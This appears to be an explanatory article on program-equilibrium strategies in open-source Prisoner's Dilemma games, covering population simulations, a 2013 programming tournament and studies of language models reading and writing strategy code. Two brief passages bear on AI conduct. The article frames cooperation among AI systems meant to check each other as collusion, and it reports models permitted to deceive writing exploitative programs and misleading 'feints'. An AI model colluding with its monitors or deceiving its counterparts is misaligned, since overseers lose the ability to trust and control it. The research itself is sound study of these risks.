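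4. DUPOC must therefore make up the remaining 1/9 or more.

CooperateBot and TitForTatBot can be exploited, and they are safe in these mixes only because DUPOC lowers exploiters' payoffs. DUPOC doesn't need help from either of them, so a predicted defection is the only trigger in this set that can sustain cooperation without another program's support.

### A thousand populations

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so Duclaux and colleagues simulated which equilibrium a population would reach. Programs met at random, and a program's share grew when it earned more than the population's average. The 1,000 simulated populations started with randomly drawn shares of all eight programs, and all of them ended in full cooperation.

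| Programs left at the end | Populations |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DUPOC | 955 |
| TitForTatBot and DUPOC | 30 |
| DUPOC | 8 |
| CooperateBot and DUPOC | 7 |

DUPOC's final share ranged from 15% to 100%. The survivors' shares depended on the starting mix. All three earn 2 from one another, so none can displace the others.

CUPOD died out because DUPOC exploits it. Among the three survivors it earns 2 − 3d, where d is DUPOC's share of the population, so it earns less than 2 whenever any DUPOC is present. DBot and EBot each lose a point to both TitForTatBot and DUPOC, and could outscore the survivors only if CooperateBots made up more than three quarters of the population. OBot exploits TitForTatBot, DBot and EBot by defecting while they cooperate. It scores zero against DUPOC and its own copy, so its share shrinks as the programs it exploits become scarce.

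DefectBot died out for a similar reason. DUPOC can also grow in a population made up almost entirely of DefectBots, because it loses nothing to them and earns 2 from its own copies. If one program in a thousand is DUPOC, it earns 0.002 on average, while DefectBot earns 0. A single player gains nothing by switching from DefectBot to DUPOC, but a small group of DUPOCs does gain. The advantage is tiny at first, so DUPOC can take a very long time to spread.

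DUPOC can also invade the partly cooperative mix of CooperateBot, OBot and EBot. It earns 1.5 against that mix, as much as the mix's own members do. It earns 2 against other DUPOCs, while the mix averages about 0.8 against DUPOC.

Duclaux and colleagues treat this result as a warning, because they consider it collusion when AI systems that are meant to check each other cooperate.

### How much depends on the chosen programs

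Without CUPOD in the set, all 1,000 populations still reached full cooperation. Adding two trolls, one that defects only against DUPOC's exact text and one that defects only against CUPOD's, lowered the share to 97.5%. The troll that targets DUPOC cooperates with DefectBot, so DefectBot gets 3 points from it and DUPOC gets 0. In a few populations, DUPOC became so rare that it almost never met a copy of itself, and 23 populations were still defecting when the simulation ended.

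Duclaux and colleagues then added CIMCIC and DIMDID, two programs that search for proofs of conditional statements. All the populations cooperated again, and CIMCIC survived alongside DUPOC in every one. CIMCIC acts like DUPOC, but its text is different, so the troll doesn't recognise it. A trigger based on conduct can therefore survive attacks on one text if players write it in more than one way.

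The open question about proofs matters somewhat more. In the results so far, DUPOC can't find a short enough proof that DBot or EBot cooperates with it, so it exploits both. If short enough proofs exist, DUPOC cooperates with both bots and gets 2 points instead of 3, and each bot gets 2 instead of −1. In that case, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting at the end. The fully cooperative equilibria were unchanged.

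None of these sets contains PrudentBot, which defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot would cooperate with DefectBot. If the proofs PrudentBot needs are short enough, it outscores the three survivors whenever CooperateBots are more than twice as common as TitForTatBots, so it would break some of the equilibria in the first table. If the proofs are too long, it earns only 3c, like DefectBot, and the equilibria don't change. CooperateBot's survival in most populations may therefore be partly due to PrudentBot's absence.

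### The 2013 tournament

An open contest doesn't depend on one research team's choice of programs. Alex Mennen ran one on the discussion site LessWrong in 2013, in which each of the 21 entries played every other entry once. Mutual defection earned 1 point instead of 0. A program that didn't answer within ten seconds scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent scored as if that program had defected.

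According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. Much of their success was luck. Even the three identical CooperateBots scored differently, at 24, 26 and 28. A participant later reran the whole tournament 100 times, and the programs ranked differently by average score.

| Entry | What it did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
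|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | cooperated only with CooperateBot | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | defected in every original match | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | acted at random, mostly defecting | 39 | 35.0 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | cooperated half the time at random | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | cooperated half the time at random | 38 | 32.0 |
| caa | used OBot's rule | 32 | 31.1 |
| Three CooperateBots | always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 each |

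All three leaders in the reruns mostly defected. Selbram hadn't intended this, and had expected to meet many simulators and cooperate with them. Selbram's program simulated its opponent, with an extra check meant to make it defect against programs that did no meaningful simulation. Another participant found that, of the programs that had cooperated with selbram's, all but two would always have cooperated with DefectBot too. Defecting scored well because so many entries failed to punish it.

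The field was also fixed, so exploiters always had programs to exploit. OBot's rule came eighth of 21 in the reruns, yet OBot died out in every population that Duclaux and colleagues simulated from the original eight programs. One commenter had suggested running several generations, so that programs would have to do well against other successful programs. Quinn's program would probably have done worse in such a contest, because it gets the same scores as OBot against CooperateBot (2), TitForTatBot (3) and DUPOC (0).

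Quinn's program exploited the time limit by waiting nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that ran it twice would run out of time and get 0 instead of 1. To guard against slow opponents, several entries, including the four longest, used timers that stopped a slow simulation and made the program defect. These timers make slowness a trigger, so a program can set them off by doing a long analysis, even if it wasn't written to stall.

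Random programs caused a different problem for simulators. If a program runs a random opponent once and the opponent cooperates, the program may cooperate too, but the match uses a new random draw, so the opponent may then defect. Running the opponent several times would expose most random programs, but few entrants had expected to face any. Some entries malfunctioned. One crashed whenever it simulated a program that simulated others, which its author hadn't noticed because the test environment behaved differently. Another cooperated with DefectBot and defected against its own copy, which its author knew when submitting it.

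Triggers based on how code is written did badly. The programmer whose entry came fourth in the reruns reported that most of its mutual defections, apart from those with random programs, were with entries that reacted to the composition of its source code or, like caa's, used confused tests of behaviour. Another participant had planned an entry that would treat any language feature it couldn't analyse as a defection. After reading the submissions, he decided this would have been unreasonable for at least one feature, since the four longest programs all used it and his own would have too.

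Mennen was disappointed with the results and saw little point in repeating the contest without better rules. A 2014 successor gave programs a safe way to simulate one another and replaced the single round with 100-round matches. Eleven programs entered, and the low scorers dropped out after each stage. In 963 of 1,000 runs, the same three programs tied for first place, cooperating with one another throughout the final. All three simulated how the opponent would respond to a defection, then cooperated if it would punish them and defected otherwise.

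These winners therefore treated a retaliation clause as a reason to cooperate and the lack of one as a chance to exploit the opponent. The result supports writing programs whose code shows that they will retaliate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reading code, because in a 100-round match a program can also punish defections after they happen.

### Language models as readers and authors

Few people in 2013 could write a program that made sense of arbitrary code. Language models can now attempt it. To test how well, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They checked the answers by running the strategies. The question is a ten-round version of the test TitForTatBot applies.

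The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced class names with meaningless ones, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. Less capable models did better when they reasoned in writing before answering, which raised Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40% to 80%. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance. These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably read code better.

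Overall accuracy gives equal weight to missing a defector and mistaking a cooperator for one, but a program needs the rate of each error. The strategies also came from a library written for other purposes, and none was designed to mislead these models, as a strategy in a real match might be.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had a language model, Kimi-K2, write the programs. Two copies of the model each submitted a Python program, and the programs played ten rounds against each other. The copies did this ten times, and before each rewrite they saw the opponent's previous program and the record of play. Some copies were told only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group that they could use deception where it helped.

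The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first of the ten stages, and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and settled on variants of Tit for Tat, which respond to past moves. The models that wrote them still studied each other's programs between stages, and a second model, GPT-4o, classified only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. But the programs themselves were increasingly triggered by past defections, which don't exist in a one-shot game.

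Models told to avoid exploitation mostly wrote defences against the opponent's program and rarely tried to exploit it. Models allowed to deceive attempted exploitation most often, and only they used feints (code written to mislead its reader) more than rarely. Models told only to maximise their score did some of both defence and exploitation. GPT-4o classified each program using its code and its author's description, so these results reflect apparent intentions as well as conduct.

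Exploitation brought only moderate gains. Programs of all three types generally scored highest against cooperative programs, but the deceptive ones didn't substantially outscore their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the average payoffs through the same population model that Duclaux and colleagues used, cooperative and deceptive models were each stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the starting mix decided the outcome. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and lose 2 points when the other player takes one of theirs, the plain score-maximisers took over whatever the starting mix.

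*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* adds little evidence about triggers. Its method has o4-mini rewrite one player's program after reading the other's, with game results and error messages as feedback. The programs reached the best outcome almost at once in three games where both players always receive the same payoff, but performed erratically in a task that required two agents to collect food together. Neither setting rewards defection, so the programs needed no protection from it. The finished program doesn't read its opponent during the match, so it can't deter an opponent that changes its code after o4-mini has read it.

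### Strategies written in English

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, had players submit short English documents instead of code. One player, the dictator, holds a sum of money and either shares it equally with the other or keeps it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each of the nine strategies played both roles against all nine, including a copy of itself.

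The payoffs rise with the logarithm of the money received, so a dictator gives up little by sharing. With a sum of 60, a dictator who shares loses 0.68 and the recipient gains 3.43. The table shows these payoffs applied to the model's decisions, with counts out of nine.

| Strategy | Shares with a player who | Shared with | Received shares from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
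| Cooperation coalition | is cooperative but not overly generous | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | would share with an unconditional sharer | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | follows norms of reciprocity | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | seems cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | would share with its own copies | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | bases decisions on the recipient | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
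| Generous | (shares with everyone) | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | (shares with no one) | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

Mirror uses the same trigger as DUPOC, a predicted refusal to cooperate. It was the only strategy to receive shares from every strategy except Selfish. It leads Cooperation coalition by just 0.05, so the order of the top two means little. The gap between the conditional strategies and the two unconditional ones is much larger.

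When two Mirrors meet, sharing and refusing are both consistent with their rule. DUPOC resolves this ambiguity through Löb's theorem, but here the language model decided that they share, and another model might decide otherwise. The same model made every decision, so two players never relied on models that would judge the same case differently.

Cooperation coalition and Chivalry refuse to share with each other because Cooperation coalition punishes Generous for supporting Selfish, while Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from Generous. PrudentBot and TitForTatBot defect against each other over the same issue. Glass calculates that taking from unconditional sharers is worthwhile only if they outnumber strategies like Chivalry by more than about five to one, because a program loses five times as much when it is refused a share as it saves by refusing one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here,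 PrudentBot needs a ratio of only two to one for exploitation to be worthwhile, so protecting harmless programs with this trigger takes many more protectors.
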